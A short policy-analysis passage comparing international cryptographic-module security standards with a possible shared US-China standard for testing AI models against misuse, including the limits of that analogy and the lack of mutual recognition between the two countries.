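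The international standard has four security levels. At the higher levels, a physical module must show signs of tampering or erase its keys when someone tries to open it. Each country can decide which encryption methods to approve, so the US and China can use similar requirements for the module without trusting each other's ciphers. An AI standard could likewise define several attack budgets and let each country decide which harms to test, apart from a few that both had agreed to test.

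The comparison has an important flaw, because someone who downloads a model to make a weapon wants its protection to fail, and the developer can't replace that copy. A bank that buys a cryptographic module, by contrast, wants it to resist tampering and can replace it if it proves weak. Engineers also already knew how to build tamper-resistant modules when they wrote the standard for them, whereas AI developers are still looking for a method that works on large models.

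The shared cryptographic standard hasn't produced mutual recognition either. The US and China still run their own approval schemes, and a Chinese certificate does not satisfy US government purchasing rules. Similarly, the two countries could agree on a common AI test but still repeat each other's tests before trusting the results.
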